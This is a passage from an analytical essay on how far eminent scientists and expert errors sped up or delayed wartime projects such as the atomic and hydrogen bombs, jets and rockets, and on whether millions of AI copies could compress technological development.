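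Popp and de Klerk agree that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but think it could have afforded plutonium bombs at about $20 million each. They base this on American plants that cost $600 million and could supply 36 bombs a year. Dividing the cost of the plants by their yearly output greatly understates the cost of a single bomb, because Germany would still have needed a reactor, a chemical plant and a bomb laboratory to make one. Popp and de Klerk also argue that the German scientists deliberately avoided progress. If so, their technical mistakes mattered even less, but the evidence is mostly that they left work undone, which a lack of urgency could also explain.

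### The 1940 gas-turbine report

In June 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences told the Navy that it considered gas turbines impractical for aircraft. Its members included the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors. They thought a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 pounds per horsepower, compared with 1.1 for an aircraft piston engine.

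The committee based its estimate on heavy industrial machines. Whittle's first flight engine weighed under 700 pounds and produced about 850 pounds of thrust. A jet's useful horsepower is its thrust in pounds times its speed in miles per hour, divided by 375. At 338 miles per hour, Whittle's engine therefore produced about 770 horsepower and weighed less than one pound per horsepower.

General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army's air forces, saw Whittle's aircraft in the spring of 1941 and arranged for the engine to go to America. By then the government had already set up a committee on jet propulsion, about nine months after the report. The report therefore delayed American jet work by nine months at most, and probably by almost nothing. It was mainly about ships, and it did not stop Northrop, which had already started on a turbine, or Lockheed, which began designing a jet later that year.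 Few Americans were asking for money to build jets in 1940, so there was little for the report to block.

### Lindemann and Bush on long-range rockets

Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted in 1943 that Germany was building a rocket that could reach London. He suggested that the objects in photographs of the Peenemünde research station were decoys. British experts knew mostly about rockets that burned cordite, a solid explosive, and thought that such a rocket would have to be enormous to reach London.

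Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting weight to its final weight. Suppose a rocket needs 2 kilometres per second, including what it loses to gravity and the air, and its exhaust speed is also 2 kilometres per second. It must then start 2.7 times as heavy as it finishes, so 63% of its starting weight must be fuel. Cordite burns inside its container, which must be strong enough to hold the pressure. If the container weighs as much as the fuel, the rocket cannot reach even 1.4 kilometres per second, whatever its size. The German V-2 instead pumped alcohol and liquid oxygen from thin tanks into a small combustion chamber. It weighed about 13 tons, nearly 70% of it fuel, and carried a one-ton warhead about 200 miles.

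Lindemann had great influence but not the final say. R. V. Jones, an intelligence scientist and former student of his, argued in front of Churchill that the rocket was real. The government agreed to bomb Peenemünde, and nearly 600 aircraft did so in August 1943, more than a year before the first V-2 hit London. Lindemann's doubts can hardly have delayed the British response by more than weeks. He was also right that a rocket was a very expensive way to deliver a ton of explosive. Popp and de Klerk put the cost of the German rocket programme at 2 billion Reichsmarks, about 200 times what Germany spent on uranium research.

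Vannevar Bush, who had done much to start the atomic bomb project, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was impossible and would remain so for many years. Until 1948 he led the board that coordinated military research, which gave him real authority. In 1947 the Air Force dropped a Convair study of long-range missiles and did not begin another until January 1951. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the American Atlas entered service two years later.

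Tight budgets and the Air Force's preference for bombers also explain the gap of three and a half years that might be blamed on Bush. More importantly, any missile designed before thermonuclear warheads would have been far too heavy and inaccurate. Work on engines and guidance in those years might have brought the Atlas forward by some months, but nothing suggests that Bush's opinion was the main obstacle. His forecast was also roughly correct for more than a decade.

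### Teller's first hydrogen bomb

Edward Teller's error is the one most likely to have delayed a project. His design, later called the Classical Super, would have used a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei began to fuse. The reaction was then supposed to spread through the rest of the fuel. Bernstein (2010), in *John von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs*, recounts that Fermi suggested the idea to Teller in September 1941. About a week later Teller showed him why it would not work, but then began to doubt his own proof. In the summer of 1942, the hydrogen bomb took up about three-quarters of a meeting called to discuss atomic bombs.

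The difficulty was keeping the fuel hot. In fuel that hot, electrons passing nuclei give off radiation, which escapes and cools the fuel. Bernstein compares the process to trying to light a log with a match, where one patch burns briefly and goes out. In 1945 Fermi called all the schemes for starting the reaction "rather vague". Isidor Rabi compared Teller to an inventor who kept bringing him new perpetual-motion machines.

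In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated by hand the early stages of the fusion reaction in Teller's hydrogen bomb design. They found that it needed far more tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed. A reactor uses one neutron to make either an atom of tritium, with a mass of 3, or an atom of plutonium, with a mass of 239. Making a kilogram of tritium therefore meant giving up about 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 13 bombs like the one tested at Trinity. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that the reaction would not spread through the deuterium even if it started well, and computer calculations supported the hand results.

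Around the end of 1950 Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress the hydrogen bomb's fuel enormously. Teller had thought compression would not help, because fusion and radiation losses would speed up together. This is true only while the radiation can escape, and very dense fuel traps it. Teller then found a better way to compress the fuel, and the successful test of November 1952 used the new design.

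Bernstein thinks the designers of the hydrogen bomb could have adopted compression much sooner. In the spring of 1946 von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs proposed a bomb that also compressed its fuel, but nobody at Teller's conference that April seemed interested. A heavily modified version of their design ignited fusion fuel in May 1951, when a better design already existed. Taking up compression in 1946 might therefore have saved several years.

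That estimate assumes Los Alamos would have put enough people on the work. After the war it prioritized fission bombs, and President Truman ordered a major effort on the hydrogen bomb only in January 1950. Ulam and Teller described the successful design fourteen months later, in March 1951. Some of that time would have gone to calculations no matter who was in charge, so a delay of several months to a year is more likely. Teller also kept the subject alive when few others wanted to work on it and helped invent the design that replaced his own, so he may still have saved time overall.

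### When a check is enough

| Person or group | Influence on the decision | What corrected the error | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bothe | Main measurement behind an Army decision | Hanle's boron tests, from April 1941 | Up to 2 years to a chain reaction, none to a bomb |
| Heisenberg | Leading adviser | Rough estimates by 1942, a proper theory in 1945 | Probably none |
| Gas-turbine committee | Advice to the Navy | Whittle's engine, 1941 | 0 to 9 months |
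| Lindemann | Adviser to Churchill | Jones's intelligence work, 1943 | Weeks at most |
| Bush | Head of research coordination until 1948 | Lighter warheads, from 1952 | Some months at most |
| Teller | Chief advocate and leading expert | Ulam and Everett, 1950 | Several months to a year |

These cases mostly support the systems view. Lindemann's error did little harm because another expert could argue with him in front of the person who decided. The errors of Bothe and Heisenberg did little to set back a German bomb because Germany faced larger obstacles. Teller's error did more harm because he was both the design's main supporter and its leading expert, and secrecy left few others able to check it.

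A second opinion helps only if it is independent and reaches somebody who can act on it. Fermi, Heisenberg and Bothe all used roughly the same inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which came from a 1935 experiment at Columbia. More laboratories using that value would have repeated the mistake. Hanle's test was independent, but nobody in his divided programme kept asking for better graphite, as Szilard did. The individual view is therefore partly right about the people who find errors, since somebody has to distrust an eminent colleague's result enough to repeat the work.

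Famous errors are also a biased sample. People remember Bush's doubts because the missile eventually flew, but they forget when experts correctly rejected bad ideas, as von Neumann did with the aircraft company's missile plan. Histories also rarely record mistakes that a colleague caught within a week. Both omissions make expert error look more common and more damaging than it was. The sample is biased in the other direction too, because a mistaken rejection that nobody overturned would leave no successful invention to expose it.

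Optimistic errors have also delayed work, though lists of famous errors concentrate on pessimists. The United States spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft, and the program, cancelled in 1961, occupied engineers who could have worked on something else. Other optimistic errors saved time. Fermi's low figure for graphite's neutron absorption encouraged work on a moderator that later succeeded, and the British forecast of a bomb in two years helped persuade the Americans to start.

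## What larger samples show about exceptional people

Histories of famous projects are a biased sample too, because historians choose them partly for the people who took part. Some economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying large groups of scientists who lost an eminent colleague to sudden death or political persecution. Such losses usually have little to do with how the research was going, so later changes in other people's work are fairly good evidence of what the missing scientist had contributed.

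### Coauthors after a sudden death

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 leading life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, all aged 67 or younger and still doing research. These scientists came from roughly the top 5% of their profession, judged by citations, grants, patents and honours. The economists followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' coauthors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them to scientists with similar careers whose own eminent coauthor had not died.

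The economists weighted each paper by how often other researchers cited articles in the same journal. After a star's death, the coauthors' weighted output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%. The decline became clear only after three or four years, and their output did not recover. As a check, the economists gave the comparison group invented dates of death and found almost no effect.

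Unfinished joint work explains little of the decline, since the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier. Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than others, and the star's links to government funding panels made no clear difference. Shared subject matter was more important. Judging from the regression coefficients, the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, while the rest lost about 6%. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out the loss of favours from the star, such as influence with journal editors.

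The average star had 47 coauthors, so an 8% loss for each comes to about the output of four average coauthors (47 × 8.2%). This total overstates the number of missing papers, since some of the coauthors also wrote with each other, but it leaves out everything the star would have published.

### Outsiders who enter the field

The coauthors' losses would matter less if other people took up the work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for such people after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. It compared 3,076 of the dead scientists' narrow subfields with more than 31,000 subfields of eminent scientists who were still living. Each subfield consisted of articles that a search algorithm identified as similar to one of the scientist's recent papers.

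Papers by the dead star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so these changes imply a net increase of about 5% (0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6%). The direct estimate of the total change was also about 5%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change. These counts exclude the star's own papers, so a subfield may still have produced less than it would have if the star had lived.

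Most of the additional authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer research and mostly didn't cite the star. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Entry was strongest where the star had been most eminent. Deliberate obstruction can't explain this, because in their last five years only three of the 452 stars sat on government funding panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

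Graff Zivin told Inverse, in *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, that "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science." But the result complicates claims about time saved, because some of what a star achieved may have displaced work that other people would have started. Edward Teller's long attachment to his first hydrogen bomb design may have had a similar effect.

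The replacements in this study also took years to have their full effect, and they chose their own problems instead of finishing the star's. The director of a secret wartime laboratory could not wait for outsiders to arrive on their own, but could recruit them. The economists warned against applying their findings to sciences organised around a few very large teams.

### Dismissed scientists and émigré chemists

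The Nazi government dismissed many scientists at once, most of them Jewish. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how these dismissals and Allied bombing affected university science departments. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and the loss persisted. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissals of star scientists caused much larger losses.

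The lasting decline suggests that German departments couldn't easily replace the scientists they lost. But many of them were looking for replacements at the same time, under a government that had just excluded many of the best candidates. A university with a single vacancy in normal times would have had less trouble. A department's loss was also not necessarily a loss to science, since some of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad.

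The comparison with buildings does not apply to the Manhattan Project. A mathematician whose office was bombed could work in a borrowed room, but the project could not have separated uranium without the plants at Oak Ridge.

*German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared patents by American inventors in the research fields of émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting in the émigrés' fields rose by 31%. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

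The émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing in America, which would have made their influence look larger than it was. To check, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, before they could have chosen topics to suit an American career, and still found a substantial increase. It came mostly from researchers who were new to those fields, and inventors already working in them did not become more productive.

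Newcomers therefore entered American chemistry when eminent people arrived, but entered life-science subfields when eminent people died. This is probably because the émigrés brought knowledge that few Americans had, whereas the life scientists who died had already published most of what they had to teach. If so, exceptional people save the most time soon after joining a field that lacks their knowledge. Von Neumann's first visit to Los Alamos fits this pattern, since he already knew about shaped charges and the laboratory had hardly begun to study implosion.

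The 31% is the effect of a group of émigrés, not one person, and it covers only chemistry, where inventors usually patent their work. According to a Cato Institute brief on the research, the contributions of émigré physicists, including those on the Manhattan Project, are hard to measure because they were often secret and rarely patented.

### Mathematical talent before fame

Researchers can also avoid choosing people for their success by measuring ability before anyone is famous. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000 (Mother Jones, *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*). Those with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate, publish research, receive citations and win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics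 (American Economic Association, *Hidden genius*, 2020).

This is good evidence that people differ in mathematical ability by their late teens and that the difference matters later. It is weaker evidence of how much the ability itself contributes, because a high score may also help someone get into a better university. Even people with very rare ability produce much less research without the right opportunities. Agarwal and Gaule found that participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented participants from rich countries.

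The world therefore contains potential replacements who have never been trained. Their existence makes it less likely that a famous person was the only one who could ever have done the work, but they could not help a project already under way. For example, a gifted student who never went to university could not have taken over from Hans Bethe in 1943.

In more recent work, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang conclude that Olympiads can identify future innovators in science and engineering early. Their finding strengthens the evidence linking early talent to later innovation, but they do not estimate how much later a particular discovery would have come without these people.

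### Teams and the burden of knowledge

Over the second half of the twentieth century, teams took over much of the work that individuals had done alone. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. In the 1950s, the most cited science papers were more likely to have a single author. By about 2000, a team's paper was more than six times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

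Teams cite their own earlier papers more often, but removing those citations reduces their average advantage only slightly. The trend is good reason to doubt that the best ideas still come mainly from people working alone. It is weaker evidence on whether exceptional people matter, since many of them now work in teams, and the average team is small enough for one member to make a large difference.

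In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) attributes the growth of teams to the growth of knowledge. Each generation of researchers has more to learn than the last before it can add anything. Researchers can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for invention, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest.

Jones tested this with American patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch fields between consecutive patents, which suggests they were specialising. He found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample, so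 the result on age is less secure than the one on team size.

He also found that fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, but that people's age at first invention hardly varied between fields. He argues that few people will train for many extra years if another field offers the same reward sooner, so people in difficult fields specialize more narrowly instead.

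The burden of knowledge should make it harder for one person to contribute to several fields within a few years, as von Neumann did in the 1940s with explosives, computing and nuclear weapons. But it can also make a specialist harder to replace. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they didn't know how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. If that is true, the invention needed a team, and losing one member could have delayed it badly. The few people who can still work across several specialties may also have become more valuable, though Jones's data do not test this.

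### From papers to finishing dates

These studies count papers, citations and patents, but none measures how long a project took. Converting a fall in output into a delay requires an assumption about how much of the critical path it affects. Suppose a project has a 36-month critical path, and losing a star slows the remaining staff by the same percentage as it slowed the coauthors in the study of sudden deaths.

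| Fall in the pace of work | Delay if it affects all 36 months | Delay if it affects 12 of the 36 months | Delay if it affects only work with plenty of slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, for the average coauthor | 3.1 months | 1 month | None |
| 17%, for coauthors on the most similar topics | 7.4 months | 2.5 months | None |

The table covers only the star's influence on other people. A project would also lose the star's own work, though a well-funded one could make up some of the loss by hiring. Publishing 8% fewer papers also doesn't necessarily mean solving a particular problem 8% more slowly.

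Counts of papers can miss the most valuable work. Frisch and Peierls wrote their calculation of the critical mass in a secret memorandum, so a count of publications would leave it out. Yet it probably saved the atomic bomb project more time than most of the papers physicists published in 1940.

A few scientists produce a large share of all papers and citations, but high output doesn't show that a scientist was hard to replace. Suppose one scientist makes ten discoveries while ten rivals make one each, and each rival was also six months from making a different one of the ten. The first scientist has ten times the output of any rival but has brought each discovery forward by only six months. Another scientist might make a single discovery that nobody else would have made for twenty years. A ranking by output would put the first scientist far ahead of this one, even though this one saved more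 time.

### Typical effects and extreme ones

The studies suggest that an eminent scientist typically affects close colleagues' output by between 5% and 20%. On a project lasting a few years, that would usually mean a delay of weeks or months, and often no delay. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.2% fall runs from about 4% to 13%. That range describes uncertainty about the average, so individual stars could have had effects well outside it.

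The effect seems to grow with eminence. In the study of sudden deaths, losing one of the most heavily cited stars reduced coauthors' output by about 11%, compared with about 3% for the other stars. The difference was only weakly significant, but Waldinger's finding of larger losses from the dismissal of stars also suggests that eminence matters. Still, a group drawn from the top 5% of a profession is a poor guide to someone like von Neumann or Fermi, whose colleagues considered him exceptional even among leading physicists and mathematicians.

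The average effect can also be small even if a few people had enormous effects. If 99 out of 100 eminent people saved their projects no time and the other saved four years, the average saving would be about two weeks. Researchers studying the whole group would probably miss the one important case, while a historian who chose projects for their famous success might write only about that person.

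## Whether millions of von Neumanns would compress development

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that millions of copies of machines as able as von Neumann will one day compress decades of technological development into years. The argument relies on the history of exceptional people because it assumes that if one von Neumann sped up a project, millions would speed it up far more. AI systems already do some research, so researchers can check parts of the argument against measurements as well as history.

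### Where the phrase comes from

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) traces a related argument about speed to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In that argument, computers double in speed every two years until machines with human-level intelligence take over designing them. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the whole series ends within four years. This works only if nothing but design takes time. If each doubling also needs a new chip factory that takes a year to build, no doubling can take less than a year.

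The economist Robin Hanson (1994) also considered copying in *If Uploads Come First*. He concluded that if people could load human minds into computers, those minds would multiply quickly and wages would fall.

It is unclear who first used von Neumann as a unit of machine ability, but an early example is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He compared investment in machine intelligence with the chain reaction in Fermi's pile, and described three possible outcomes: a fizzle, a gradual speed-up of the world economy and an explosion. In the fizzle, the easy discoveries have run out and "Millions of von Neumanns only accomplish logarithmically more work than one von Neumann". The phrase "millions of von Neumanns" now suggests enormous power, but Yudkowsky used it when describing a sceptical argument that he did not accept.

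Yudkowsky again used von Neumann as a unit, this time to estimate how efficiently humanity thinks. Von Neumann's brain was not much larger than anyone else's, so seven billion human brains could in principle do the work of seven billion von Neumanns who shared their thoughts perfectly. Human civilisation achieves far less than that. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI might rival human civilisation with much less computing power than a count of neurons suggests.

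The best-known recent version of this idea comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei has a commercial interest in the idea because he runs Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, but he also gives one of the more careful accounts of what would limit such a system.

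### The premises

The argument has five premises:

- Exceptional people greatly shortened past projects.
- AI systems could match those people.
- Developers could run the systems in millions of copies, each faster than a person.
- The copies' contributions would add up.
- Thinking takes up most of the time in a project, or better thinking can remove most of the rest.

If all five premises are true, development will take much less time. People who make the argument often omit the premise about thinking time, although the conclusion depends heavily on it.

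### What one exceptional person was worth

The historical cases support a weaker claim than the argument requires. Von Neumann probably saved three to five months on the plutonium bomb, where the failure of the plutonium gun limits the possible saving to ten months, and no time on the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Wright brothers were about three years ahead of their rivals but spent most of that lead negotiating. Eminent people also delayed some projects by being wrong, and machines of the same ability could make similar mistakes.

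These estimates may still understate what many such minds could do together. Each covers a single person's work, and time saved at one step is often lost waiting for another. In the imaginary project with a material and a design, the brilliant designer saved time only if the chemist was there too. Similarly, a second von Neumann at Los Alamos would have had to wait for Hanford's plutonium, unless DuPont also had people of his ability to speed up the reactor drawings and the sealing of the fuel.

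How much time the copies would save also depends on what they would replace. Von Neumann himself saved only modest time, partly because Teller and Peierls were also available. Similarly, *The first super-intelligent AGI will be built by a team*, an online discussion, suggests that by the time the first machine of von Neumann's ability exists, everyone will have thousands of weaker AI systems working for them. If those systems have already made the easier gains, machines of von Neumann's ability will save less time than a comparison with unaided humans would imply.

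### Whether machines can match them

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave a strong reason to doubt that mental ability matters most. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he pointed out that about seven million people have an IQ above 150 and that most of them never solve a major problem. He thought people's achievements depend largely on their circumstances and their civilisation's knowledge and tools, and that these would limit a machine too. The evidence from the Mathematical Olympiad fits this, since contestants from poorer countries later published less than equally talented contestants from richer ones.

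But most of those seven million people lack the right training or equipment, or are busy with something else. A developer would copy a system already trained, equipped and working on the problem. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger against a single clever machine with few resources than against a well-funded laboratory full of such machines.

The evidence on current systems is strongest for calculation and experiments with a fixed goal. Much of it comes from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic's report on its own product. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold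 speed-up.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. This judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, the result does not show that Claude has better judgement overall. The company says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

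Frisch and Peierls contributed most by asking about pure uranium-235 at all, since the calculation that followed was fairly short. A machine's good performance on tasks set by others is weak evidence that it would have asked the same question.

### Copying and speed

The claim that AI models could be copied has better support than most of the argument, because a trained model is software. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the same forecast in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and expects each copy to soon work at ten times human speed or more.

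The reported numbers are smaller. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is more than ten times the staff of Los Alamos in 1945, though nobody claims that each agent has von Neumann's ability. Yudkowsky also allowed that the first sufficiently advanced AI might run slowly even on a large share of the world's computing power. In that case, developers could not make many copies until they had better programs or more computers.

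Copying people would help most where several tasks must wait for one person with rare skills. Bethe thought he could not replace Peierls at Los Alamos. If the laboratory could have copied Peierls, it would not have had to take a theorist from other work or wait decades to educate a new one.

Many copies of a thinker would speed up work that must be done in sequence less than one faster thinker would. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as internal combustion engines, because some inventions have to follow others. If a problem takes 100 steps that each depend on the last, a machine that thinks 100 times as fast can finish the thinking in a hundredth of the time, while a hundred copies at ordinary speed would mostly be waiting for each other.

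### Whether the copies add up

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. Yudkowsky says the team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves and four months. AI systems could have copied the skills of their best player, which the human team could not do. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and he admitted that this weakened the comparison considerably.

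How well the researchers' work combines can matter more than the number of copies. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to Nᵃ, where N is the number of equally able researchers. If a is 1, a million researchers work a million times as fast as one. If a is 0.5, they work 1,000 times as fast, and if it is 0.25, only about 32 times. In a logarithmic case like Yudkowsky's fizzle, each tenfold increase in researchers might add only as much speed as the first researcher did, so a million would work seven times as fast as one.

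The philosopher David Thorstad makes a strong case for low returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the prediction of rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in fields such as computer chess and weather forecasting. His argument is mainly against growth that keeps accelerating, and it does less to rule out a single large compression of development time, after which progress slows again.

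Yudkowsky agrees that human science scales very badly. He sees no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had far more scientists. He suspects that the main causes are bureaucracy and human stubbornness, which might not affect machines, but admits that the sociology of science is not his field. If he is wrong, and science is slow mainly because each discovery has to wait for an earlier one, extra copies will help no more than extra scientists have.

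Running many copies worked well in one project that Anthropic reported in April 2026. The problem was whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, and the researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models' performance it recovered. Two humans recovered about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. The agents did better partly because they put in about ten times the hours two people work in a week, as the argument for copying predicts. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

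Copies of one mind may also share its errors. A million copies of von Neumann would presumably all have assumed at first, as he did, that an implosion could not compress metal, and might still have needed someone like Teller to correct them. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the copies different information, and Amodei suggests specialising groups of them for different tasks. It is unclear whether this would make them as independent as people with different educations.

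### The bottleneck formula

Even perfectly coordinated copies would have to wait for experiments and construction. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this case in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), titled after his term for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells work at their own speed, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations run faster, but researchers still have to test them against real systems.

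Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, shows how much this waiting matters. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's length T, and everything else takes up the remaining 1 − p. If thinking becomes k times as fast, the project takes (1 − p)T + pT/k. Dividing the old length by the new one gives:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). The table applies the formula to a project that would otherwise take 36 months.

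| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant thinking | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30.6 months | 26.3 months | 25.3 months | 25.2 months | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 27 months | 19.8 months | 18.2 months | 18 months | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 21.6 months | 10.1 months | 7.5 months | 7.2 months | 5 times |
| 0.95 | 18.9 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months | 1.8 months | 20 times |

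If thinking takes up 30% of a 36-month project, doubling its speed saves 5.4 months. Going from ten times as fast to instant saves only about a month. The case for a huge compression therefore depends more on the share of time spent thinking than on how brilliant or numerous the machines are.

The relevant p is thinking's share of the critical path, not of the money or working hours. Los Alamos cost much less than Hanford, but its implosion design was just as urgent as Hanford's plutonium. The plutonium route gives a rough idea of p for an industrial project. Wigner's group finished its reactor design about four months after Groves took charge, the first Hanford reactor started about 20 months later, and the Trinity test came about ten months after that, 34 months in all. Much of the 20 months went on detailed drawings and technical problems, so thinking continued after Wigner's group finished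 its design. If thinking took up a third of the 34 months, doing it all instantly would still have left about 23 months.

Amodei approaches the same question through what economists call marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are of little use once it runs out of planes. He suggests treating intelligence in the same way and asking how much more of it would help with a particular task. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* similarly treats intelligence as an input whose value depends on the project. Amodei lists five things that could limit progress when intelligence is plentiful:

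- The speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware.
- Missing data, as in particle physics.
- Complexity that makes some systems inherently unpredictable.
- Laws, habits and other human constraints.
- The laws of physics.

Amodei nevertheless guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By the formula, AI could make every project ten times as fast only if thinking took up at least 90% of the time. But he is mainly counting discoveries, and he thinks many of them are independent of each other. A laboratory that runs ten three-year projects at once completes ten times as many as a laboratory running one, though each still takes three years. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments must be done in sequence and take time however clever the experimenter is.

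This makes his forecast more plausible but less relevant to a single urgent project. Millions of copies might discover hundreds of useful things in a few years and still not finish a particular bomb, aircraft or drug much sooner.

### Whether better thinking removes the waiting

The best objection to the formula is that better thinking can change both p and the other steps. A better experimenter may need fewer experiments, or find a design that is easier to build. If better thinking also removes a fraction r of the other work, the project takes T((1 − p)(1 − r) + p/k). With p at 0.3 and instant thinking, the 36-month project takes 25.2 months if r is zero, 12.6 months if r is one-half, and about 2.5 months if r is nine-tenths.

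Good ideas have sometimes reduced the amount of building and testing a project needed. The Wrights tested small wings in a wind tunnel instead of building a full-sized glider for each shape. Robert Christy's proposal to use a solid core in the plutonium bomb may have saved Los Alamos months of experiments on uneven implosions.

Other steps were harder to avoid, because better thinking cannot always replace measurement. Somebody had to measure how often plutonium-240 split spontaneously, and even Wheeler, who had worried about reactor poisons, could not have calculated how strongly xenon absorbs neutrons. Better thinking can still prepare for a surprise of this kind. The spare fuel channels helped because they gave the engineers a margin against something nobody could predict precisely.

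Amodei's main example of wasted time is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that its inventors adapted from the immune systems of bacteria. He says biologists knew about the bacterial system from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing. This overstates how long the idea was available. Researchers first reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but did not establish that they were part of an immune system until the mid-2000s. In 2012, two groups working independently published the first papers showing how to aim the system at chosen DNA. A brilliant reader of the literature might have saved several years, but probably not 25 without the experiments in between.

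Proteins are a better test because both sides used them as an example. The Technium mocked a scenario in which an AI works out how artificial proteins fold within hours and has advanced nanotechnology a few days later. Yudkowsky suggested that nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter" if predicting protein structure turned out to be a purely cognitive problem. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold made accurate predictions for many proteins, which removed much slow laboratory work. Kelly had therefore underestimated what computation could do, though AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Advanced nanotechnology did not follow within a few years, but this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who was imagining a superintelligence using the predictions.

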